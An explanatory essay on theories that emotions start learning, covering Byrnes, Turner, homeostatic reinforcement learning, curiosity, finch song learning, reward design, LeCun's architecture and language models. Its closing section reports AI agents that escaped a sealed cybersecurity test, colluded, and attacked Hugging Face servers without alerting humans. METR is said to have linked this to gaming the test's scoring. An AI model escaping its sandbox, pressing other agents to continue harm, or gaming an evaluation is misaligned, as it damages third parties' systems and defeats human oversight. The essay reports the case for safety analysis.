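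Finding the circuit would make the theory easier to test. Marblestone writes that researchers have found it in tickled rats, but Byrnes is more cautious. A 2023 study linked part of the midbrain to rats' laughter, but Byrnes doesn't know which cells combine the signs of danger and safety. Destroying one small area of the hypothalamus reduced rodents' laughter more than tenfold. However, other evidence suggests this area is involved in defence, so the damage may have removed the sense of danger or accidentally destroyed neighbouring cells.

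### How to test Byrnes's proposal

The best-supported part of Byrnes's theory is that brains contain inborn circuits with their own sensory information. The mouse's circuit for escaping birds is an example, and the great variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem also fits this idea. In fruit flies, smells go both to a learning centre and to a separate region that Byrnes compares to the steering subsystem. Marblestone points out that about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons in flies send signals to different compartments of the learning centre. This suggests that a brain can train many circuits with different signals, as the theory requires.

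There is less evidence that people have thought assessors. Byrnes expects to find them mainly in and around the striatum, but their exact location and workings are conjecture. His account of how people detect others' feelings is even weaker. He supports it partly by introspection and partly by saying he can't think of another way to build most social instincts.

Cook and Mineka's results also show that the simplest version of the proposal is incomplete. A monkey that watches another panic at flowers is distressed while it sees flowers. If its assessor learned from any active concept, it would learn to predict fear from flowers, but it doesn't. The theory didn't predict this result, though Byrnes could add that an inborn snake detector has to be active before this kind of distress can train the assessor. That would also fit Mineka and Cook's finding that distress faded in observers who couldn't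 see the snake.

Rats could provide a more direct test. Researchers would repeatedly play a tone just before tickling a young rat, which should start to chirp at the tone. In a second group, they would block the signal from the laughter circuit to the assessor that they think predicts laughter, but leave the rest of the circuit intact. These rats should still chirp when tickled but never learn to chirp at the tone. If they learned it as quickly as the first group, either the researchers had chosen the wrong assessor or Byrnes was wrong about how the connection forms. The same result for every plausible assessor would be strong evidence against the theory.

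A simpler experiment would use rats without a cortex, which still play. Byrnes couldn't find any study that recorded whether they chirp while playing. If they were healthy and playful but never chirped, even when tickled, that would be evidence against the claim that the basic laughter circuit lies below the cortex.

Byrnes's theory also assumes that the cortex learns from scratch. If inherited wiring instead put a concept such as "friend" in the same cells in everyone, genes could connect those cells directly to an emotion, and the brain would not need an assessor.

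### Turner's argument about the genome

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks that genes can't locate such concepts in the brain. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will eventually learn what a tree is, but the engineer can't write a program before training that will find this concept inside it. Turner argues that genes likewise can't build a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, so they can't directly make people afraid of death. He says the same about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner, and someone else's higher status.

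Each concept may form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, and genes could connect an emotion to that place. Turner replies that people born blind also care about others, even though their brains are organised very differently. Sutskever made a similar argument using the example of children who had lost half their brain.

Turner accepts that genes can use information from the senses. For example, they could build a circuit that detects cute faces from signals in the eye and produces a reward. He concludes that complex values must come from fairly simple inborn machinery, such as rewards, and from what people learn with it. He and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, in which a person's values are many separate influences on their decisions, strengthened by past rewards.

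He first put the chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, raised it to 8%, and then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old criticism of the idea of instinct. Newly hatched chicks peck without being taught, but researchers traced the pecking to movements that develop inside the egg. Calling the pecking innate had discouraged people from asking how it develops.

One reader objected that newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting the bodily reactions of older parts, so concepts become connected to inborn circuits as they form. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can produce a bodily reaction. This objection is close to Byrnes's proposal. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

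Byrnes and Turner agree that genes can't pick out a learned concept in advance, and that most adult desires are learned. According to a comment on *The heritability of human values*, describing the inborn reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. Byrnes and Turner disagree mainly about how specific the inborn circuits are. Byrnes expects separate circuits for desires such as the wish to be admired, while Turner thinks simpler rewards may be enough.

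The desire for admiration shows how hard it is to tell whether a goal is inborn or learned. Byrnes argues that this desire is inborn because children want respect from a very young age, often when it brings them no obvious benefit. He adds that he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. But a baby gets food and comfort from approving adults thousands of times, and could learn to value approval for its own sake. An adult who has learned to value approval might well want it most from someone everybody else admires.

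*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory on the grounds that genes influence people's values. Shard theory can accommodate this, because genes that made a simple reward stronger would also affect what people learned from it. A child who enjoyed touch more than most might grow up to care more about company.

The inborn signals researchers have found in animals don't settle the dispute either. The lonely mice's neurons respond to touch, and chicks approach a shape they can see, but Turner allows for both. To show that he is wrong, researchers would need to find an animal that reacts emotionally to something its senses can't detect directly, such as its rank in a group, before any simpler reward could have taught it to care.

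## Whether drives, curiosity or prediction start learning instead

An inborn signal doesn't have to be an emotion to start learning. Ullman's program learned to recognise hands using a detector that didn't rate anything as good or bad. Hunger, curiosity or prediction might also be enough to start an animal's learning without emotion.

### Reward from bodily needs

A newborn mammal soon has to learn where its milk comes from, and hunger could supply the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how. They define a drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set point, the level that the body tries to maintain. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

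reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for some nutrient is 10, a meal adds 2, and the drive is the distance squared.

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is five times as rewarding to an animal at level 4 as to one at level 8, and an animal that is already full learns not to eat it. If the drive were the plain distance, the reward would be 2 at both levels.

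Animals usually have several needs at once. Keramati and Gutkin's general formula raises each shortage to a power, adds the results and takes a root. One version for food and water is

drive = √(food shortage⁴ + water shortage⁴)

For an animal that lacks only food, this equals the distance squared, as in the table. But if the animal at level 8 is also short of water by 3, the meal reduces its drive only from about 9.85 to 9, so the reward falls from 4 to about 0.85. This fits the observation that an unrelated need makes food less rewarding.

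Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximizes this reward will keep its body as near as possible to the set point, provided that later rewards count for less. An animal at level 4 that eats and goes directly to 10 gets a reward of 36. If it first starves down to 1, it gets −45, and then gets 81 for eating and returning to 10. The total is again 36, so without discounting the animal has no reason to avoid starving. If a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, the detour gives a total of 27.9, so the direct route is better.

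The model can explain why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers presented animals with the same cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop was large on the first day but gradually shrank and was gone by the eighth. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point.

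Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a meal's benefit from taste and other sensations in the mouth, because nutrients take time to reach the blood. In their account, very tasty food can lead to overeating because the estimate is too high. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies their model to salt, whose taste affects dopamine differently depending on whether the animal needs salt.

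A newborn could therefore learn to find milk without fear, anger or affection. But the model doesn't explain why the girl in the park ran from the dog, since a bark doesn't use up nutrients or cool her down. We could add safety to the list of bodily levels, but her brain would still need a way to register that a bark lowers her safety, and according to the theory, fear provides it.

### Whether hunger is an emotion

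The theory could still explain the newborn's first meals if hunger were an emotion. In *Hunger*, McCullough (2021) writes that hunger is "starting to look an awful lot like an emotion", at least as evolutionary psychologists define one. Hunger deals with a particular survival problem and changes other judgements to help solve it. For example, a starving person will eat something bitter that they would normally reject as possibly poisonous.

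The philosopher Mohan Matthen disagrees, arguing in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023) that hunger is simply a desire to eat. Emotions evaluate a situation and leave open what to do about it, so a person who has suffered a loss may mourn, seek solitude or keep busy with work. Hunger directly motivates eating, without any evaluation. This is only a difference of degree, however, because a hungry animal also has many ways of getting food, and Matthen emphasises that it learns them.

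Matthen says that another philosopher, Patrick Butlin, denies that hunger is a desire and thinks it only changes what the animal finds rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin's model fits this view well, because in it hunger determines how much a meal is worth and the animal learns from the meal. Matthen replies that a desire to eat can also lead to learning. If a hungry visitor to a strange city finds delicious food down an obscure street, the visitor is more likely to return to that street when hungry again.

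MacCormack and Lindquist studied people who get "hangry", or angry because they are hungry. They propose that people feel hunger as an emotion only when something unpleasant is happening and they interpret their bad feeling as, say, anger. A newborn presumably can't make this interpretation. If the proposal is right, hunger could start a baby's learning well before the baby could feel it as an emotion.

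Even if hunger counts as an emotion, learning to feed wouldn't show that babies need anything like fear or affection.

### Reward for learning progress

A baby who has just been fed will still shake a rattle or drop a spoon from a high chair again and again. Curiosity could explain this. One way to build curiosity into a machine is to reward it for learning progress, meaning an improvement in its predictions.

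Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *From hardware and software to kernels and envelopes*, compare the learner to someone in a control room full of unlabelled buttons and dials. Pressing buttons at random would teach this person very little. It is better to find a few buttons whose effects are becoming clearer and keep pressing those. A simple formula for the reward is

reward = earlier prediction error − later prediction error

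Suppose a baby's reward equals the drop in its prediction error. If its error for a rattle falls from 6 to 4, the reward is 2. A blank wall gives no reward because it is perfectly predictable, so the error stays at 0. The flicker of an untuned television also gives no reward, because the error stays high however long the baby watches. A reward for surprise alone would keep the baby watching the television.

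Kaplan and Oudeyer describe an experiment with a four-legged robot that had a camera on its head. The robot moved each motor back and forth in a regular wave, choosing the speed, distance and timing. It tried to predict how each choice would change the camera's picture, and it preferred choices that improved its predictions.

At first the robot's legs wobbled without moving it anywhere, which was easy to predict and therefore unrewarding. After about half an hour, it happened to shift its body, usually by stepping backwards. The prediction error rose, then fell as the robot repeated similar movements. It explored ways of going backwards and then began to discover turns. After about three hours, it could typically walk forwards, backwards and sideways and turn left and right, although nobody had given it the goal of walking. Kaplan and Oudeyer point out that a robot built to approach a particular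 object might never have learned to walk backwards or spin.

The robot's designers had helped it by building in regular back-and-forth leg movements, which are a large part of walking. The experiment shows that curiosity can lead to useful skills in a body well suited to them, but a baby has many more muscles to coordinate and may need more guidance.

Curiosity also fades differently from hunger. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, notes that hunger goes away after a meal and returns when the body needs food again. Curiosity about a particular thing tends to go away for good once the animal has learned about it, unless the animal forgets. Food also helps at once, whereas knowledge helps later, when the animal uses it to get something else.

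A reward for learning progress can't start the first learning, because an animal that isn't yet learning to predict makes no progress. In Baldassarre's analysis, this kind of curiosity also needs one part of the brain to acquire knowledge and another to measure the change. Once learning has begun, curiosity can direct the animal to whatever it learns about best.

### Whether curiosity is an emotion

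Many animals seem to be curious. Infant rats in a new maze run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners. Pigeons and monkeys will give something up to find out whether a reward is coming, even when they can't affect the outcome. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, which builds on work by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, argues from such cases that curiosity can't require much thought. If being curious meant wanting to know something, a rat would need some concept of knowledge. If it meant having a question in mind, a rat would need concepts such as "what" and "where".

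The paper proposes a simpler mechanism, in which the brain produces a signal when it fails to recognise or predict something relevant. This signal directly triggers inborn or learned movements, such as looking, approaching and sniffing, and makes them attractive. Learning then feels rewarding and the signal weakens. The rat doesn't have to represent knowledge as its goal, just as a hungry animal can want to eat without wanting nutrients. Sloman's designs also start the search directly, but they don't need the learning to be rewarding.

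On this account, curiosity could start early. Infants in their first months look longest at new things of medium complexity, which they can keep learning from. Their curiosity also favors faces, voices speaking their native language, and anything that seems to move by itself.

The paper calls curiosity an affective state, a broad category that also includes moods, desires and pain, but doesn't say whether it is an emotion. Curiosity probably fits the working definition of emotion, since an unfamiliar object triggers it, it makes investigating seem good, and it changes what the animal does and learns. Panksepp would include much of it in SEEKING. But curiosity doesn't rate the object itself as good or bad for the animal. When the girl first sees a dog, curiosity may draw her closer whether the dog is friendly or dangerous, and she needs fear or pain to learn which dogs to avoid.

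If curiosity is an emotion, it is probably the theory's best candidate for starting general learning, and it can't be an alternative to emotion. The narrower question would then be whether fear, anger and affection are also necessary, and there is little reason to think they are for learning to walk or handle a rattle.

### General signals and inborn urges to move

Empowerment is a reward for keeping many options open. In a world where actions always have the same effects, we can measure it by counting the different situations an agent could reach in a given number of steps and taking the logarithm. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. From the middle it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. From a corner it can reach only three, so its empowerment is about 1.6. An agent that seeks empowerment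 will therefore leave the corner even if it gets no other reward for leaving.

Baldassarre separates empowerment from curiosity because empowerment measures what the agent's actions can do, not what the agent has learned. An animal would still need to learn something about the effects of its actions before it could estimate its options.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks that a signal like this, together with curiosity, explains how infants learn to move. Simulated agents that maximise their options can learn to balance poles and walk on two legs, so Cannell sees little need for a separate inborn reward for each skill. The same signal could later make a child interested in what her parents think, because their thoughts affect what she can do. He thinks even a desire for social status could grow out of a general desire for control.

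Byrnes disagrees. He thinks babies have inborn urges to stand, walk and grasp before they have any evidence that doing so is useful. His main example is that newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, though flapping is equally useless to both at that age. A baby bat can't know that it will one day fly. Byrnes compares this to deciding whether to carry a set of lock picks. You can't estimate their value without knowing where you will be, because they may give you more options in a city but are just extra weight on a remote mountain.

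Cannell replied that an animal only has to estimate its options from what it knows now. A newborn's estimates would concern things like controlling its limbs. He thinks bats flap and human babies flail because of how their arms are built, since a bat's are long and a baby's are short. He allowed that bats might also inherit a tendency to make simple flapping movements, which they then improve.

Byrnes also pointed to the stepping movements that newborn babies make long before they can walk, and to rats without a cortex, which still move much like other rats. Cannell answered that humans depend on the cortex far more than rats do and clearly have to learn to stand and walk. The stepping movements are good evidence that walking doesn't start from a general signal alone. But they could be a reflex, which can occur without an urge to walk.

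Byrnes's best argument may be that specific rewards speed up learning. If two agents have identical bodies, but one has only a general reward for empowerment and the other also has a reward for standing, the second should learn to stand sooner and more reliably. Evolution could therefore have favored the extra reward. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that evolution did so. Byrnes accepts that general signals also matter, since a baby with an unfamiliar gripper attached to its hand would eventually learn to use it.

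Simulation could test the argument about bats. Researchers would give the same general signal to one simulated body with a bat's wings and another with a baby's arms, both too weak to fly. If only the winged body flapped persistently, Cannell's explanation would be much more plausible. If neither did, bats probably inherit something more specific. Researchers could also test whether real bats flap when they grow up away from other bats, which Byrnes assumed but hadn't checked.

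Neither explanation relies on fear or affection. An urge to stand may simply be an inborn goal. It doesn't correct a bodily shortage, so it isn't a drive in the usual sense, and it doesn't seem to be a response to any event.

### Learning by prediction

An animal can learn a lot without any reward. Suppose the girl, as a baby, watches a ball roll behind a sofa. If she expects it to vanish and it comes out at the other end, the difference between what she expected and what she saw can correct her next prediction. This error concerns what happens, not how good it is, so the ball doesn't have to matter to her. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about much else, but both think that the parts of the cortex that process the senses learn largely this way.

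Some learning must therefore start without emotion. Emotion could still affect what the baby looks at, and so what she learns to predict, but the learning itself doesn't need it. A thought assessor also learns by prediction, though it predicts inborn reactions.

Prediction alone doesn't explain what an animal wants. A baby that only tried to make its predictions accurate could do well by lying still in a dark, quiet room until it starved. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015) address this problem in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* by giving the animal inborn expectations about its own body. In their theory, the animal expects to have enough glucose, and a shortage counts as a prediction error. It can't remove this error by changing what it expects, so it has to act. It also learns that eating a burger, for instance, will later raise its glucose, so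 it can eat before the shortage becomes dangerous.

This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's theory, stated in different terms. They note that a drive can also be described as surprise, which mathematicians measure as −ln p, where p is the probability of being in a given state. If an animal expects its nutrient level to follow a bell curve centred on 10, its surprise grows with the squared distance from 10. On a suitable scale, a meal at level 4 again reduces surprise by 20, and a meal at level 8 reduces it by 4. Whether we call 10 a set point or an expectation, something inborn has to supply it. Pezzulo and colleagues' theory still needs inborn preferences, even though it doesn't need a separate reward signal.

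### How a young finch learns to sing

Song learning in birds combines prediction with trial and error, and it is hard to say what motivates it. A young male zebra finch listens to an adult tutor, often his father, and usually memorises the song by about 35 days of age. He then practises, without needing food or praise for getting it right, until his own song settles at about 90 days.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in six young male birds as they practised singing. The birds lived with their parents until they were about 47 days old. The researchers then put a fluorescent dopamine sensor in Area X, a brain region specialised for singing, and recorded each bird alone from day 61 to day 100.

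The six birds sang 25 syllables between them. The researchers took 124 measurements of the sound of each attempt at a syllable, and calculated how far it was from the version the bird would sing as an adult. An attempt counted as good if it was closer to the adult version than the previous 11 attempts had been on average. For example, an attempt 8 units away was good if the average was 10 units, but bad if the average was 6.

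About a quarter of a second after a syllable began, dopamine rose for the best tenth of attempts at 24 of the 25 syllables and fell for the worst tenth at all 25. This response depended on whether the bird had improved on his recent attempts, as a prediction error would, and not just on how close he was to his target. Over the next several hundred attempts, the song tended to change in whichever direction had produced more dopamine. A later *Author correction* fixed a processing error in 15.9% of the audio and amended some of the text, but the conclusions didn't change.

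Comparing attempts with the bird's own adult song doesn't by itself show that dopamine rewards copying a tutor. If dopamine rewarded some arbitrary quality, such as high pitch, the song would get higher as the bird matured, and the attempts with the most dopamine would be the closest to the adult song even if the bird had never tried to copy anyone. Another analysis helps to rule this out. When a bird was adding a sound from his tutor's syllable, dopamine was higher after attempts that included the sound.

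Kasdin and colleagues say that to show dopamine causes the learning, researchers still need to raise or lower it after particular syllables in young birds. In adults, researchers had already changed the pitch of a syllable by activating dopamine fibres whenever the bird sang it high. Xiao and Roberts (2026) report in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* that when they suppressed dopamine signals at the start of adult birds' songs, the songs gradually and severely deteriorated.

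The bird needs a memory of the tutor's song and a way to detect mistakes before any of these signals can reward good copying. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) built a model in which prediction supplies both. A simulated circuit hears the tutor's song repeatedly and learns to cancel it, so the expected sounds produce little activity. When the bird later sings, the circuit doesn't cancel sounds that fail to match, and the activity that remains is the error. The researchers used these errors to train a simple agent, which learned to copy recordings of real finches. The best version of the circuit also responded much as neurons in adult finches did when the researchers played noise over their songs or deafened them.

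In this model, learning without reward produces the reward signal for later learning, so the bootstrapping doesn't start from an emotion. But the circuit only detects a mismatch between the bird's song and his tutor's. Something inborn still has to make that mismatch count as bad, perhaps through the connections between the circuit and the dopamine cells. Otherwise the bird would have no reason to change his song.

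### What makes the finch want to copy

Vikram Gadagkar, who led the dopamine experiment, calls the learning "internally motivated" in the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025). The motivation doesn't look like a bodily drive, because a wrong note doesn't deprive the bird of anything its body needs. It isn't quite curiosity either, since curiosity should disappear once the bird knows the song, and adult males still respond to their mistakes.

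Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, found that this motivation competes with others. Thirsty adult males went to a water spout after about 78% of signals when alone and silent, less often when singing, and least often when singing to a female. The researchers also played a distorting sound over one of the birds' syllables. When the birds were alone, dopamine fell after a distorted syllable and rose after an undistorted one. When a female was present, the difference between the two responses was less than half as large, but her calls during the song triggered dopamine.

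The signal for a wrong note has some features of an emotion. An event triggers it, it counts as bad, and it changes what the bird does later. But it lasts only a moment and is confined to a small part of the brain, whereas fright at a barking dog takes over the whole child. Roeser and colleagues found the signal in all 19 recordings from Area X and in only 2 of 9 from a neighbouring region, although the prospect of water affected both regions. The wish to copy a tutor is probably an inborn rule rather than an emotion or a drive. The rule would turn a remembered sound into a goal, much like the copying mechanism in Sloman's design.

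Emotion may still affect which song the bird remembers. *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation* reports that young males that approached their tutor more often to listen also copied him better. Birds that lived with a tutor throughout, or met the same one again, scored about 65 for similarity to his song, while birds that heard only recordings scored about 48. A drug that increases dopamine activity made young birds approach more. Perhaps they feel something like affection for the tutor, or a live bird holds their attention better.

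To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make the birds less attracted to company without making them less attentive, while letting them hear the tutor as often as other birds do. If they still copied him as well as other birds did, affection would matter only because it brings a young bird within earshot. If they copied him poorly, social feeling would play a more direct part in learning.

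## Reward signals for artificial agents

A young finch seems to have an inborn rule that turns a remembered song into a goal. An engineer can write a similar rule into an artificial agent in a few lines of code, and can add others that resemble fear, hunger or curiosity. By 2017 researchers had been trying this for nearly 20 years. Moerland and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning agents and thought such signals could make learning more efficient.

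### Adding an emotional signal to the reward

The usual method is to add an internal signal to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + w × emotional reward

The designer chooses the weight, w. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building, earning 10 for each delivery and losing 0.5 for each step. The shortest route takes four steps, two of them beside an open staircase, and a detour takes eight. A fall would destroy the robot, so it can't learn to avoid the stairs by falling down them. The designer therefore adds a signal like fear, worth −1 for each step beside the stairs. One office is right next to the stairs, and the robot can reach it only by the four-step route.

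| w | Total for the short route | Total for the detour | Ordinary delivery | Delivery to the office by the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Takes the short route | Delivers, for a total of 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | Takes the detour | Delivers, for a total of 4 |
| 5 | −2 | 6 | Takes the detour | Stays where it is, for a total of 0 |

The added signal changes the robot's best course of action, so the designer has to choose its weight carefully. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 turns a careful robot into one that is useless to anyone who works by the stairs.

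A designer who only wants faster learning can reward changes in the signal instead. The robot would lose 1 when it reached the stairs and gain 1 when it left them. Over a trip that starts and ends somewhere else, these add up to 0, so the short route is still the best. If later rewards count for less, the general formula is

added reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where Φ (phi) is the designer's rating of a situation. This is the formula for prediction error without the reward, r. If the ratings are good, they give the agent a head start, much as inborn values would, without changing its goal. An emotional signal that works like a prediction can therefore speed up learning and leave the goal alone, while one that works like a reward usually changes the goal too.

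Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agents did better with a small added penalty for thirst than when rewarded for fitness alone, so an added signal can help a limited learner. But thirst is a drive, and to find out whether anything like fear or affection helps more than a drive or a curiosity bonus, researchers would have to compare all of them in the same agent and spend equal effort tuning each. Moerland and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people's emotional feedback helped an agent learn faster in a grid world without the agent needing emotions of its own.

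### A learner with inborn and learned ratings

*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design. Its imagined network starts with no concepts, only inborn signals that rate raw sensations, for example sweet tastes as good and sour ones as bad. The network forms concepts by observing its surroundings, which requires no emotion. When an inborn signal goes off, every concept active at the time takes on some of that signal's rating. The agent can then approach or avoid things before they reach its senses directly.

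In the design, pain and the enjoyment of food are inborn, while fear and craving are learned anticipations of them. Wang uses this distinction to argue that Barrett's theory doesn't explain how learning begins, asking, "how can there be constructed emotions when no constructs have been learned?" Barrett could answer that a newborn has a general sense of good and bad before it has any emotions, which is close to what Wang proposes.

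Wang compares an inborn signal to a tap and a learned rating to the cup that it fills. If the agent keeps seeing the sign of a meal and no meal follows, the rating fades and the sign loses its appeal. Fears have to fade more slowly, because an animal that avoids a danger gets no reminders of it. When something threatens a source of reward, anger temporarily stops the rating of that source from fading, which gives the agent time to deal with the threat.

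Wang offers this as a theoretical framework and applies it to humour, psychopathy and advertising. It may explain them well, but that can't show that an agent with these signals would learn faster than one without them. Testing that would require training such an agent and comparing it with a well-tuned baseline on a task that either could fail.

### LeCun's fixed cost

The best-known proposal for inborn motivation in a machine is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta. His agent tries to minimise a single number that measures its discomfort. The module that computes this number has two parts, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The intrinsic cost, which training can't change, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent. The critic learns to predict future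 values of the intrinsic cost.

LeCun suggested giving a robot costs that correspond to pain, hunger and instinctive fears. These costs would rise when something pressed on the robot too hard, when it got dangerously hot, or when its battery ran low. A robot with legs could also have a cost that drives it to stand up and walk, much like the inborn urges that Byrnes attributes to babies.

The agent plans by imagining what its actions would lead to. LeCun (2022) set out the steps in a lecture. The agent considers a series of actions, and a world model, which is a learned model of how things behave, predicts the situation after each one. The cost module rates every predicted situation, and the agent looks for the series with the lowest total:

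total cost = C(situation 0) + C(situation 1) + … + C(situation T)

It then carries out the first action. This would let the parcel robot avoid the stairs without a special penalty for being near them, if its world model predicted the fall and its intrinsic cost included the damage. LeCun also proposed using the planned actions to train a faster system that acts without planning, much as a practised action becomes a habit in Rolls's account.

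Fixing the intrinsic cost prevents an agent from ending all discomfort by learning that nothing is uncomfortable. But someone still has to decide what the cost should measure, and Byrnes argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal leaves this open. LeCun had presented the design as a route to machines that people can steer, and that are even kind and empathetic. Byrnes thought it might be one, but only if someone worked out an intrinsic cost that produces kindness. There is no sensor for whether a person is being treated well, as there is for heat.

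Researchers have continued to develop the world model. *CriticJEPA* (2026) and *LeWAM* (2026) both work with joint-embedding predictive architectures, the kind of model LeCun favours. *LeWAM*'s ethics statement says that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms. Engineers would want those anyway, but the requirement is a reminder that a good world model doesn't by itself supply the inborn fears LeCun described.

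### Abilities without inborn emotion

Language models are the strongest counterexample to the idea that learning depends on emotion. A model starts with random connections and learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, and later use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* cites LeCun's 2016 comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which prediction is the cake, learning from labelled answers is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. The lecture applies this comparison to language models, but adds that reinforcement learning may take up a larger share of the computing than the cherry suggests when developers train agents.

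Large language models can write programs, explain the law and translate between languages, and have settled open problems in mathematics, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture. No one gave them inborn fear, affection or hunger. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that most of what they know comes from predicting text. A model can learn from every word it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands of words and learn only whether the final answer was right.

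Reinforcement learning can still make a huge practical difference. In one of Byrnes's examples, a model must get 20 steps in a row right to solve a problem, and it has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If training raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time. The model could already take each step before this training, even though the improvement looks like a new ability. Some of Byrnes's readers thought he underrated this training, because a small change in a model's goals may matter more than a vast number of facts.

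Who is right makes little difference to the theory of emotion. The reward for a correct answer in mathematics isn't an emotion either. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, went further by learning without human examples. It surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

A defender of the theory could fairly object that people wrote the text that language models are trained on, and that people have emotions. Byrnes notes that a model trained only on text may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. Once the model can operate tools, such a prediction can become an action that serves a goal. The model didn't need an inborn dislike of cold to acquire this pattern, but the people it learned from probably did. Human emotions may therefore have been necessary for the text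 to exist. But the theory is that the learner itself needs emotion, and language models are a counterexample to that as a general claim about learning.

The claim that emotions are innate sources of goals that start learning could still be true of animals. A newborn can't learn by reading, so it has to collect its own experience while staying alive. An animal that learned only to predict would have no reason to eat.

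The counterexample also leaves open whether emotion makes learning more efficient. In *We need a field of reward function design* (2025), Byrnes contrasts a person, who learns to drive with about 30 hours of practice, with the effort to build self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts, 15 years and about $5 billion. The 30 hours leave out the many years the person had already spent learning to see and move. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), Byrnes attributes human intelligence mainly to a powerful learning algorithm centred on the cortex, rather than to emotion, and says this algorithm differs from the one in language models.

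### Emotion concepts learned from text

A model that predicts what people write has to learn a lot about emotion, because a frightened character acts differently from a bored one, and a furious customer writes a different letter from a contented one. The model therefore forms concepts of fear and anger that it did not start with.

A language model's concepts of emotions could affect what the model does. If desperate people in its training text often cut corners, activity that represents desperation might make the model more likely to cut corners on a programming task. Researchers can test this by finding the pattern of activity that represents an emotion, strengthening or weakening it, and checking whether the model's actions change. An effect would show that the concept affects behavior in some of the ways an emotion does, but not that the model feels anything.

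It also wouldn't support the claim that emotions start learning, because the model would have learned the concept first. It would fit better with Barrett's view that a learner can build emotions out of concepts it gets from other people. A designer who left emotion out of the reward could still end up with an emotional agent.

### Knowing and caring

An agent can also have a concept that has very little effect on what it does. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who earlier argued that the genome supplies much of an animal's wiring, describes a case in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each in an environment that should have been sealed. They got out and began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined a several-day attack on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Before running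 code on those servers, one agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent urged it to continue, and it did. A few agents left, but almost none tried to alert a human.

Zador concludes that the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care. He says an agent *knows* that an action is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and *cares* if the fact changes what it does. Like Adolphs, who identifies an emotion by its function, Zador sets aside the question of whether the agent has feelings.

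The definition of caring is too broad, since it includes an agent that attacks a server *because* the attack would do harm. It should also require that expecting an action to do harm makes the agent less likely to take it. The agent that objected did care a little, since the thought of harm made it stop briefly, but it lacked a motive strong enough to withstand pressure from another agent.

Zador suggests looking to biological brains for such a motive, because in them a small set of wants keeps lasting control of a much larger cognitive system. His example is hunger, which persists however much a person learns. The safety training of a language model, by contrast, comes late and is easy to remove. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone similarly writes that a learning machine can learn almost anything, and that the brain's steering subsystem determines what the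 learner has to learn. He thinks this is where neuroscience has the most to offer AI safety.

The attack supports Zador's view that knowledge of right and wrong can fail to guide an agent, but it doesn't show that his remedy, an inborn want, would have done better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. If so, the agents already had a persistent want, but for the wrong thing.

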